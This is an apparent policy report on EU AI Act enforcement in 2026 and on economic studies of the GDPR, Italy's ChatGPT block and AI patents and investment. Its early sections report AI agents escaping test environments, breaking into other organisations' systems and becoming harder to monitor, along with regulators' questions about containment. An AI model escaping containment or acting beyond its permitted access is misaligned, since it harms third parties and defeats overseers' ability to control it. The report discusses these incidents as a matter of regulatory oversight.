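A designated authority may still lack staff who can examine a model. At the end of July 2026, just before enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) warned that success would depend on governments properly designating the authorities and giving them adequate resources, which suggests that not all of them had done so.

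The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that same week that the evaluation unit had 36 people. An earlier reply to Parliament, reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández), gave more than 40 in the safety unit. By any of these counts, a few dozen people have to judge the safety of the world's most advanced models.

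Soares notes that the Commission has only proposed 38 new posts for the Office and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The posts would increase the Office's staff by about a quarter. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, prematurely reported that the Office was already expanding.

The Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel advises on how to test models and can formally alert the Office to a systemic risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about developers losing control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers at AI companies and for firms that build products on other companies' models. These could help a small team find breaches that companies do not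 report.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group that campaigns for stricter oversight, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its staff on the few companies with the most capable models. This makes sense for large-scale risks, but it would leave the Office less time for its other task of supervising companies that build tools such as hiring software on their own models.

### The first requests to model makers

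European regulators had acted against model makers before, as Italy's data protection authority did over ChatGPT, but the AI Office has a new power to ask how a company tests its models and keeps them under control. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Two days later, Borak reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

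Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes the requests to more than 30 companies as a separate set about copyright, including the summary of training data. According to Mätzler, only makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that these covered security, including whether models run in environments from which they cannot escape. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the other two topics were external evaluation and monitoring how models are used.

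In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin writes that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

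These escapes exposed a weakness in the Act, which relies on companies to report their own serious incidents "without undue delay". According to Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a required report on an incident in May. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the company did file a report on another incident from the spring, but that the Commission would not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the deadline.

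In November, several research and campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament published an open letter urging EU leaders to make full use of the Commission's powers. The letter, which Uuk summarises, also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as test results. The missing report supports that request, because a regulator that learns of an incident months later, or from the press, cannot rely on questionnaires alone.

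### From a request to a fine

On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not concluded that either company broke the law.

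The Act gives the Commission, which acts through the AI Office, a series of increasingly strong powers:

1. **Request.** It can demand documents and information by a set date. A company that refuses, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine for that alone.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The company must give access, which can include the source code.
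3. **Corrective measures.** It can require the company to meet its duties or, if an evaluation has raised serious concerns, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The company may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
4. **Fine.** It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine before the EU Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

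The Commission can fine a company without taking every step. For example, it could fine a company for having no copyright policy without testing its model. The maximum fine is the same for refusing a request as for managing risk poorly. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be 3% of turnover, or €600 million.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Those measures would affect many more organisations than a fine would, because employers and public offices whose software runs on a model could lose it at short notice, even if they had complied with every rule.

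The Commission also has political reasons to be careful. In July 2026 US President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets. Campaigners fear that such threats will discourage the Commission from using its new powers. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years.

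### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the AI Act does not cover the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

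An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It has also told Soares that makers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run.

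The Act's text partly supports each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's systems is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident hardly fits that definition. The Commission can point out that some duties begin before release. For instance, a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training. But this duty is much narrower than a duty to keep the model contained.

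Scannell's reading seems closer to the wording of the rules when nobody outside the company has used the model. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a model can do the same damage before its release as after.

The dispute matters less if a model was already on sale in Europe, because the exemption covers only activity before release and would not protect later tests. Bot Mutiny reports that both incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, but Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models involved as the company's flagship. Part of the case could therefore depend on when each model became available in Europe.

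Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that another approach would be for the AI Office to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their promises under the Code of Practice for the models they sell. Both companies have signed the code, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. This would avoid much of the argument about testing, but the code is voluntary and the Office would still have to show that a company had breached the Act itself.

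Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its powers are poorly suited to these incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out to Soares that the Act is built around placing products on the market. The Commission cannot recall a model that nobody has bought. Pandit adds that a company can say it has shut down the model concerned and now uses a different one. He wants regulators to specify what safeguards they could demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem.

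### What four months of enforcement can show

The requests show that the AI Office considers the security of the most capable models and the copyright duties of a larger group of makers urgent. No evaluation has become public, so it is not yet clear whether the office can test a model well enough to contradict its maker.

The requests also cannot show whether enforcement slows the use of AI. They went to suppliers, whereas the adoption surveys count the firms that use AI, and any effect on those firms would take time to appear. Answering a questionnaire costs a company that makes large models little, so it has little reason to pass that cost on. A restriction on a popular model would be a much stronger test, because researchers could compare firms that depended on that model with firms that used another supplier's.

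## What earlier European rules did to firms

The AI Office has not yet restricted an AI model, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in the spring of 2023. Economists have used the block to study how programmers and investors respond when an AI tool suddenly becomes unavailable. A larger body of research covers the GDPR, which in May 2018 changed how firms across the EU could handle personal data, while American firms without European customers could carry on as before. Both are natural experiments because each affected one group but not a similar one.

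### Comparing two changes

Comparing a firm's figures before and after a new rule is misleading, because other things change at the same time. Researchers therefore usually compare two changes, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if European and American firms each stored 100 terabytes of data on average before the EU passed a privacy law, researchers would compare the change in European firms' storage after the law with the change in American firms' storage over the same period.

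| | Before the law | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European firms | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| American firms | 100 | 150 | +50 |

effect = (120 − 100) − (150 − 100) = −30

Without the law, European firms would presumably have stored 150 terabytes instead of 120, so the law reduced their storage by 20%. A journalist might report that storage fell by 20%, although European firms store more than they did before the law.

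The calculation assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the law. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups changed in parallel in the months before the law. The calculation also assumes that the law doesn't affect the comparison group. If American firms also delete data because some of them have European customers, the calculation will understate the law's effect.

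### The block and the fine

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation on its own initiative after press reports, according to its later decision in the case, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI cut off access from Italy the next day. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists a lack of information for users among the regulator's grounds. The Garante also saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the model, and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

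On 12 April 2023, the Garante offered in a press release, *ChatGPT*, to lift the block if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. The service returned on 28 April. By then, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and introduced an age check. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Garante welcomed more transparency and rights "for European users", so people outside Italy benefited too.

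The formal case went on for three more years. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform people properly (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also ordered OpenAI to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

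The court ruled that the Garante was no longer the right authority. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers to a single lead authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act against it. In February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU office and became the lead. The court rejected the Garante's argument that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then. It held that a case must move to the lead authority if the company gains one before the final decision.

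Whether OpenAI broke the law therefore remains unsettled. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court examined only the first of the company's ten objections. As of Cross-Border Data Forum's March 2026 comment, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

The emergency order changed the product within a month, while the fine came to nothing three years after the bug. This strongly supports giving regulators the power to suspend a service. Only the Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the same dispute over jurisdiction should not arise under them.

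### Programmers without ChatGPT

Three studies used GitHub, a website where people store and share code, to measure the block's effect on programmers. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) appeared while the block was still in force. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different result. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for four months.

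| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Italians compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days before, up to five after | Four working days before, four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
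| Overall result | Releases down about 50% for two days | No significant change in output | Output down 6.4% |
| Less experienced users | No significant change in releases | About 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days | Output down 15.2% |

The 50% fall in the first paper applies only to programmers who named an employer or other organisation, and only to releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can install. About 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a given day, so the fall was only roughly 1.2 percentage points. The paper found no significant fall in broader measures of their output. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the 50% result, so it is out of date as a measure of the block's effect.

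The two later studies differ on beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners produced more without ChatGPT, and that project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. They suggest that beginners struggle to spot the chatbot's mistakes and lose time on them. Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite, and beginners in their study had still not fully recovered four weeks after the block ended.

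The difference in the studies' lengths can't fully explain why they disagree. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to reveal the effect because software development takes weeks. But in their own data, output fell most in the first week, by 7.9%, and that week includes the four days covered by the other study.

The 6.4% estimate also depends on which weeks before the block are used as the baseline. In the weekly estimates by Bonabi and colleagues, Italian output was already falling relative to France and Portugal before the block. It was about 6% higher seven and eight weeks beforehand than in the final week. None of these early differences is statistically significant, so the data pass the usual test for parallel trends. But compared with just the last four weeks before the block, the same estimates imply a fall of only about 4%.

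Many Italians also got around the block, which would make its measured effect smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT completely. The simplest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of concealed entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, rose by about 9% that week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also remained available, though Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many programmers had switched to it.

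All three papers cover public code written four months after ChatGPT's release. Together they suggest that a month without it reduced Italian programmers' output by a few per cent at most, but the evidence on whose output fell is contradictory.

### Investors during the block

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in the EU and in the UK. During Italy's block on ChatGPT, shares in information and professional services, the Italian industries best placed to use it, did about 9% worse than expected from the matched firms. The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly.

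Losing ChatGPT for four weeks is very unlikely to have cut a firm's value by 9%. If lost access had caused the fall, prices should have recovered when the service came back, but Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable recovery in the following two months. They suggest that investors remained uncertain about future privacy regulation. If so, the study measures fear of regulation more than the usefulness of ChatGPT, and would support critics who say that uncertainty is itself harmful.

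One month of share prices in two industries can reflect a lot of other news, which weakens the result. Bertomeu and colleagues checked whether these firms react more strongly to any bad news about Italy. They found no similar fall in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt. This makes the result more credible, but it doesn't rule out the effect of news about the firms themselves.

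Their comparison of financial analysts is more convincing. It compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same Italian company, so news about the company cannot explain a difference between them. Analysts in Italy became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast in a given month, relative to those abroad. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate. They also found fewer signs of AI-generated text in Italian analysts' reports, which suggests that at least some analysts obeyed the block.

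### The GDPR, data and apps

The best-known estimate of the GDPR's cost to firms comes from Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), who used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than would be expected from the American firms' records.

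Demirer and colleagues then estimated that data would have to become 20% more expensive to make firms cut back this much. The estimate depends on their model of how firms combine data and computing power to produce information, and is not an observed price increase. In September 2025, according to PPC Land, Mario Draghi, the former central banker who criticised EU regulation in his 2024 report, gave a similar figure for European firms' extra data costs.

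The study's main weakness is that it covers only one provider, so a European firm that moved its files to a competitor or to its own servers would appear to have reduced its storage. But the study measures what firms did, which makes it better evidence than the surveys of their worries.

Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a larger effect on mobile apps. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR had caused about a third of them to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the regulation took effect.

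Google was also removing apps from its store in the same period for its own reasons. *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps* (2022) argues that Janssen and colleagues largely measured those removals. Its best evidence is that Apple's App Store had no similar drop, although the GDPR applied there too. It also points out that the EU accounts for less than 20% of app revenue, so it is doubtful that so many developers would have withdrawn an app worldwide because of a European law.

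This criticism seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR made a third of all apps disappear. Some developers may still have abandoned apps that were not worth the cost of compliance, but outsiders cannot separate the two causes without Google's records of why each app disappeared.

### The GDPR, investment and new products

American venture capital funds, which invest in young companies, became more cautious about Europe. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of 97,717 deals between 2014 and 2019. After May 2018, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The estimated loss was about $1.6 billion a year. Deals by European investors did not decline significantly.

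The share of European deals with both American and European investors rose by 37 percentage points, mainly because Americans joined as junior partners. These deals don't count as American-led, even though they include American money. The 21% fall in American-led deals therefore overstates how far American investors withdrew, and the fall in the amount invested is probably the better measure.

The comparison with deals in the United States creates another problem. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston because of the GDPR, the gap grows by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. Other events in those years, such as the American corporate tax cut of 2017, could also have made the United States more attractive. Two of the four economists acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute, an American think tank on data policy. The support isn't evidence that the numbers are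 wrong, but it is a reason to look for confirmation from other researchers.

Evidence from Germany is more favourable to the GDPR. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2024) used a long-running survey of innovation to compare firms that the GDPR affected with similar firms that it affected less. They found no fall in product innovation overall, but affected firms shifted from radically new products towards smaller improvements to existing ones.

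Defenders can cite this as evidence that regulation changes the direction of innovation more than its amount. But the direction matters too, and the Porter hypothesis does not predict a shift away from radical novelty. Every German firm with customers or employees has to follow the GDPR, so the comparison would also show no effect if the law discouraged all of them equally.

### Small firms and effects over time

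On the whole, these studies support the critics' prediction that regulation is harder on small and new companies. New ventures raising money for the first time lost more American investment than those seeking another round, and companies whose business depends on data lost the most. One reason besides the fixed cost of compliance, according to NBER's summary, is that investors know less about a company nobody has funded before. Lead investors also backed EU ventures closer to home, with the average distance from their headquarters falling by 14%.

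Websites show the same pattern. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covers 6,387 websites in 24 industries and finds that the smallest lost the most visits. In Italy during the ChatGPT block, shares in smaller and younger firms fell by about 7% more than those in larger and older ones. That result is less comparable, because it concerns losing a cheap tool rather than the cost of obeying a rule.

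Large companies can gain from a privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the outside companies that provide websites with advertising, analytics and similar services. Just after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers, and the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Websites that want to limit their legal risk tend to drop little-known suppliers first.

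The studies disagree about whether the effects last. Websites were using as many outside suppliers as before by the end of 2018, and American investors partly returned to Europe. But visits to websites kept falling, from 4.9% lower three months after the GDPR took effect to 10% lower after 18 months, although nearly a quarter of the sites had gained significantly.

These results are compatible if firms and investors responded to different things. Investors grew used to the GDPR and found local partners who understood it. The loss of website visits grew as authorities enforced the law, rather than when the compliance deadline passed. A firm may do the minimum when a law starts to apply and change its website properly only after a competitor is fined.

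### Costs without benefits

Defenders of the GDPR fairly object that this research measures firms' losses but not the benefits to people. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, found that studies of the law's wider impact mainly measure economic and competitive effects and rarely examine whether it achieves its stated aims.

Researchers have sometimes counted an intended effect of the law as a cost. The GDPR tells firms to keep no more personal data than they need, so a firm that deletes old customer records is doing what the law intends. Part of the 26% fall in storage is therefore a success, though the cloud provider's figures can't show how much of the missing data was personal or useful. Janssen and colleagues estimated that the loss of apps reduced the benefit to users by about a third, but they did not count any gain to users from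 apps that had stopped collecting their contacts or locations.

People did use some of their new rights. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023) found that a company that tracks visitors to travel websites could no longer track about one in eight consumers, because they could now refuse. This shows that many people prefer not to be tracked when refusing is easy. It doesn't show how much they would pay to avoid tracking, so the benefit to them can't be compared with the cost to firms.

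The studies of the ChatGPT block have a similar limitation. The four-week block harmed programmers in Italy, while users elsewhere in Europe also gained clearer information and a right to opt out. Comparing Italy with France measures only the differences between them, so it includes the harm to Italian programmers but not the benefit both countries shared.

Some benefits of the AI Act should be easier to measure. Researchers can count how often an applicant-ranking tool rejects qualified women, or how often a city wrongly stops someone's welfare payments, before and after the duties apply.

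### What carries over to the AI Act

The GDPR covers almost every organisation that holds a customer list or a payroll, but the AI Act's heavy duties apply to a limited list of uses, so they are unlikely to have a large effect on the whole economy. If the high-risk duties reduced investment in the systems they cover by 21%, the same as the fall in American-led deals, total AI investment would fall by about 2%. This assumes that a tenth of AI systems are high-risk, as CEPS assumed in its cost study, and that they receive a tenth of the investment.

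For companies in that tenth, the effect could be larger than anything the GDPR caused. Most firms could comply with the GDPR by changing how they handled data, without changing their main business, but a start-up that sells only hiring software has to redesign and document its one product. The finding that new, data-dependent ventures lost the most funding is therefore a warning for such companies, and it applies here better than the average effects do.

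None of the GDPR studies isolates the effect of Article 22, the rule on fully automated decisions, which is the part of the GDPR most similar to the AI Act's rules for hiring and public benefits. They mostly measure the effects of rules about collecting and storing data. They therefore don't show whether an employer would find it much easier or much harder to have a person review rejections than to reorganise ten years of customer records.

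The Italian block is a poor guide to the effects of compliance duties because it came without warning, removed the tool entirely and ended within a month. Firms have known about the high-risk duties for years and may keep using their software if they comply. The block is more useful for predicting what would happen if the Commission restricted a popular model. A restriction would disrupt firms more now because they depend on such models far more than they did in early 2023, but they could also switch to competing models that did not exist then.

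The AI Act's effects will be easier to study than the GDPR's in one respect, because researchers can find comparison groups within the EU. The GDPR applied to nearly everyone there, so they had to look for comparison groups in the United States. Under the AI Act, they can compare a European company that sells software for ranking job applicants with one that sells software for scheduling their interviews. The two companies share the same customers and operate in the same economy under the same labour law, but only the first faces the high-risk duties.

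The full effect of those duties will probably come some time after they begin in December 2027. If employers and software companies behave as website owners did under the GDPR, many will wait for the first large fines before they change much.

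## Patents, investment and product launches since the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so studies can so far detect only how companies reacted in anticipation of them. For example, a founder planning a recruitment product in 2022 could have read the Commission's 2021 proposal, decided that such software would become expensive to sell in Europe and built something else. If studies find no effect, companies did not visibly change course in advance, but the duties may still prove costly once they apply.

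### AI patents around the proposal

In the most ambitious study, which the London School of Economics published in July 2026, Tomić and Dragičević compared growth in AI patent applications from the EU, the United States and the rest of the world. They selected about 102,000 applications for core AI methods, such as neural networks, from 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. They made the same comparison for privacy technology around the time of the GDPR and for green technology around the time of the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme.

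| Law and year used | EU | US | Rest of world | EU, stricter count | US, stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, 2018 | +23% | +47% | +40% | +71% | +44% |
| Green Deal, 2019 | +20% | +3% | +25% | +21% | +8% |
| AI Act, 2021 | +98% | +79% | +102% | +127% | +105% |

The stricter count includes only patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three countries. Tomić and Dragičević treat either as a sign of quality.

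European patent applications declined in none of the three fields, and in AI they grew faster than American ones. This contradicts the critics' most extreme argument, that European innovation collapses as soon as Brussels announces a law. It is little evidence of the AI Act's own effect, however, because the AI figures compare only 2021 with the average of the previous five years. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, three years before the Act passed, and most applications filed that year probably covered research that had begun earlier.

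The figures also don't show whether anything changed in 2021. If European AI patents had grown by a steady 28% a year since 2016 and American ones by 23%, the table would look nearly identical. One of the study's robustness tests suggests that something like this happened. Tomić and Dragičević moved the date of the AI Act back three years, before any proposal existed, and still saw signs of an effect. They interpret this as anticipation, but European AI patenting may already have been growing faster.

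The comparison with the United States has another weakness, because American companies apply to the European Patent Office mainly for inventions they want to make or sell in Europe. If the Act had deterred them, they would have filed fewer applications there, making the EU look better by comparison. The stricter count may also favour Europe, because it includes a team from Germany, Belgium and France but not one from California, Texas and New York.

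Patents are also a poor measure of the products that the Act regulates most. European law does not allow patents on computer programs as such, and many software companies rely on secrecy or speed instead. Tomić and Dragičević selected patents on general methods, whereas the Act's high-risk rules apply to particular uses of AI. Their data would not change if a start-up dropped a plan to use a standard model to rank job applicants.

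### A synthetic Europe

Tomić and Dragičević also used synthetic control, a method for cases where no single country makes a good comparison. Researchers take a weighted average of several countries that did not pass the law, choosing the weights so that the average matches the earlier scores of the country that did. Suppose that country scored 40 and then 50 in the two years before the law. Country A scored 30 and 40, and country B scored 50 and 60, so an equal mix of the two matches it. If A then rises to 50 and B to 80, their average is 65. If the country with the law scores 60, the law's estimated effect is −5.

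Researchers test whether −5 is unusual by repeating the calculation for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law. If many of these calculations give effects of similar size, the −5 could easily be due to chance.

For AI patents, the mix that best matched the EU was:

synthetic EU = 0.50 × US + 0.22 × UK + 0.19 × South Korea + 0.10 × Switzerland

The weights add up to slightly more than one because of rounding. Tomić and Dragičević drew the mix from a pool of 11 countries. They used the panel of 33 mentioned in their abstract for a different calculation. In 2021 the EU's share of AI patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than the mix predicted. This result ranked seventh of twelve when compared with those of the 11 fake laws, which is close to the middle, so it is no evidence of an effect in either direction.

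The test could not have met the usual 5% threshold anyway, because with only twelve results to rank, even the most extreme one would have a one in twelve chance, or 8%, of coming first by luck. If the paper reports both figures on the same scale, the synthetic EU also differed from the real one by about 5 points in a typical year before 2021, which is more than the estimated effect. Half of the synthetic EU consists of American companies, which also have to follow the AI Act if they sell in Europe.

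Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that they cannot make stronger claims about the AI Act from a single year of data. In their abstract, however, they go further and conclude that the three laws fostered innovation when governments combined them with industrial policy.

### The 2% figure

Tomić and Dragičević estimate that regulation accounts for only about 2% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States. They used data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 to estimate how closely research and development (R&D) spending, as a share of GDP, is associated with each of six factors. They then multiplied each estimate by the difference between the EU and the United States on that factor.

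Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51% of the gap, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. Venture capital accounted for 12% and market integration for 8%. Regulation accounted for the least, 1.7%, with a margin of error from −4.0% to +9.7%. The shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap.

This figure measures regulation by a general OECD index of how far a country's rules restrict competition, for example through licences or state ownership. A country with the strictest AI law could still score well on that index. The data also end in 2023, before the AI Act passed, so the figure is not evidence about the Act. The 34% for public research is partly arithmetic, because total research spending includes public research.

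As a check, Tomić and Dragičević looked at the gap itself. They write that it widened steadily, from 0.82% of GDP in 2005 to 1.40% in 2023, and did not accelerate when any of the laws arrived. Their own averages show a different pattern:

| Period | EU | US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | 1.98% | 2.78% | 0.80 |
| 2018–2020 | 2.13% | 3.21% | 1.08 |
| 2021–2023 | 2.22% | 3.55% | 1.33 |

The gap was no wider in 2015–2017 than in 2005, so nearly all of the widening came after 2017. Critics could point out that the GDPR took effect in 2018, but a boom in American technology companies would explain the timing equally well, and the EU's own spending rose throughout. The conclusion about the AI Act still holds, because the gap grew slightly less after 2020 than in the three years before.

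### Subsidies and signals

The EU increased its spending on AI research and computer chips while it prepared the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević tried to separate the effect of the law from that of the spending, but the two rose together so closely (a correlation above 0.95) that the calculation became unstable. They therefore attribute the growth in AI patents to the whole package. That is a fair reading of their data, but it doesn't show whether the law was harmless or did damage that subsidies offset. The package also includes the Chips Act, which the EU adopted in September 2023, two years after the last AI patents in the comparison and so too late to affect them.

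Tomić and Dragičević use the GDPR as an example of regulation without subsidies. In the raw count, European privacy patents lagged behind American ones, which fits the theory that rules need public money to encourage innovation. In the stricter count, Europe was ahead, even without subsidies. They conclude that the GDPR discouraged weak patents but not good ones. If so, subsidies may matter less than the rest of their argument requires.

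They also tested whether companies respond to a law or to the years of policy documents that precede it. AI patents correlated much more closely with the growing number of EU documents about AI, 17 in all, than with the date of the proposal. Companies may have read these documents as a commitment to AI, but officials also tend to write more about a technology when it is booming, which would produce the same correlation.

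The comparison with the United Kingdom is more useful because the UK has no AI Act. AI patents grew by 51% there and by 87% in the EU. However, the UK was leaving the EU in the same years, which may have hurt British research independently of AI law.

### AI in healthcare

In a leaflet, COCIR, a trade association for makers of medical technology, predicted that the AI Act would raise compliance costs by 30% to 40% and warned that European patients would get AI-enabled devices three times later than Americans.

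Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, looked for early signs of such damage in six years of data on approvals of AI medical devices, new patents and venture capital for healthcare start-ups. They compared the periods before and after the Act's announcement and found no sustained, statistically significant change. The exception was the OECD's data, in which the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed, but that difference may have existed before the announcement.

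Device approvals are closer to what the Act regulates than general AI patents are, since each approval is for a product that a hospital can buy. Device makers also have good reason to plan ahead, because developing and testing a device can take years. The result is therefore better evidence than the patent study that companies did not pull back early, but it is weak evidence that they lost nothing, because a modest effect is hard to detect in a small, fast-growing market.

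The EU's stricter Medical Devices Regulation began to apply in May 2021, a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so a fall in approvals could have been due to either law.

COCIR's prediction is about what will happen once manufacturers have to comply, which for most devices will not be before August 2028. Browne Jacobson's *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026) lists software for diagnosis, for monitoring critical bodily functions and for supporting clinical decisions among the devices concerned. Nobody can test the prediction yet, and Graham and Nur Akcan have not refuted it.

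### Start-ups and venture capital

The evidence on start-ups comes mainly from student work and points the other way. One thesis compared more than 55,000 AI start-ups and found that fewer were founded in the EU, relative to the United States, after April 2021. Critics had predicted this, and the large sample makes the finding worth following up. But the data end in 2023, soon after ChatGPT set off a wave of new companies in the United States, which would produce the same gap even if Europe had no AI law.

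Another thesis, *AI in Business* (Ion, 2025), written for a master's degree at the Central European University in Vienna, compared France with the United Kingdom and estimated that AI regulation lowered the share of firms using AI by 35 percentage points. It deserves almost no weight. Only 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, so in most countries the estimated drop is larger than the entire share of firms using AI. Comparing only two countries also can't separate the law's effect from that of other differences between them. Ion recommends caution because the Act had been in force for only a year.

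Venture capital figures are firmer but harder to interpret. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), American venture capital between 2020 and 2025 came to €1.33 trillion, of which 34% went to AI. Europe's came to €252 billion, of which 18% went to AI. American venture capital investment in AI was therefore roughly €452 billion, about ten times Europe's €45 billion.

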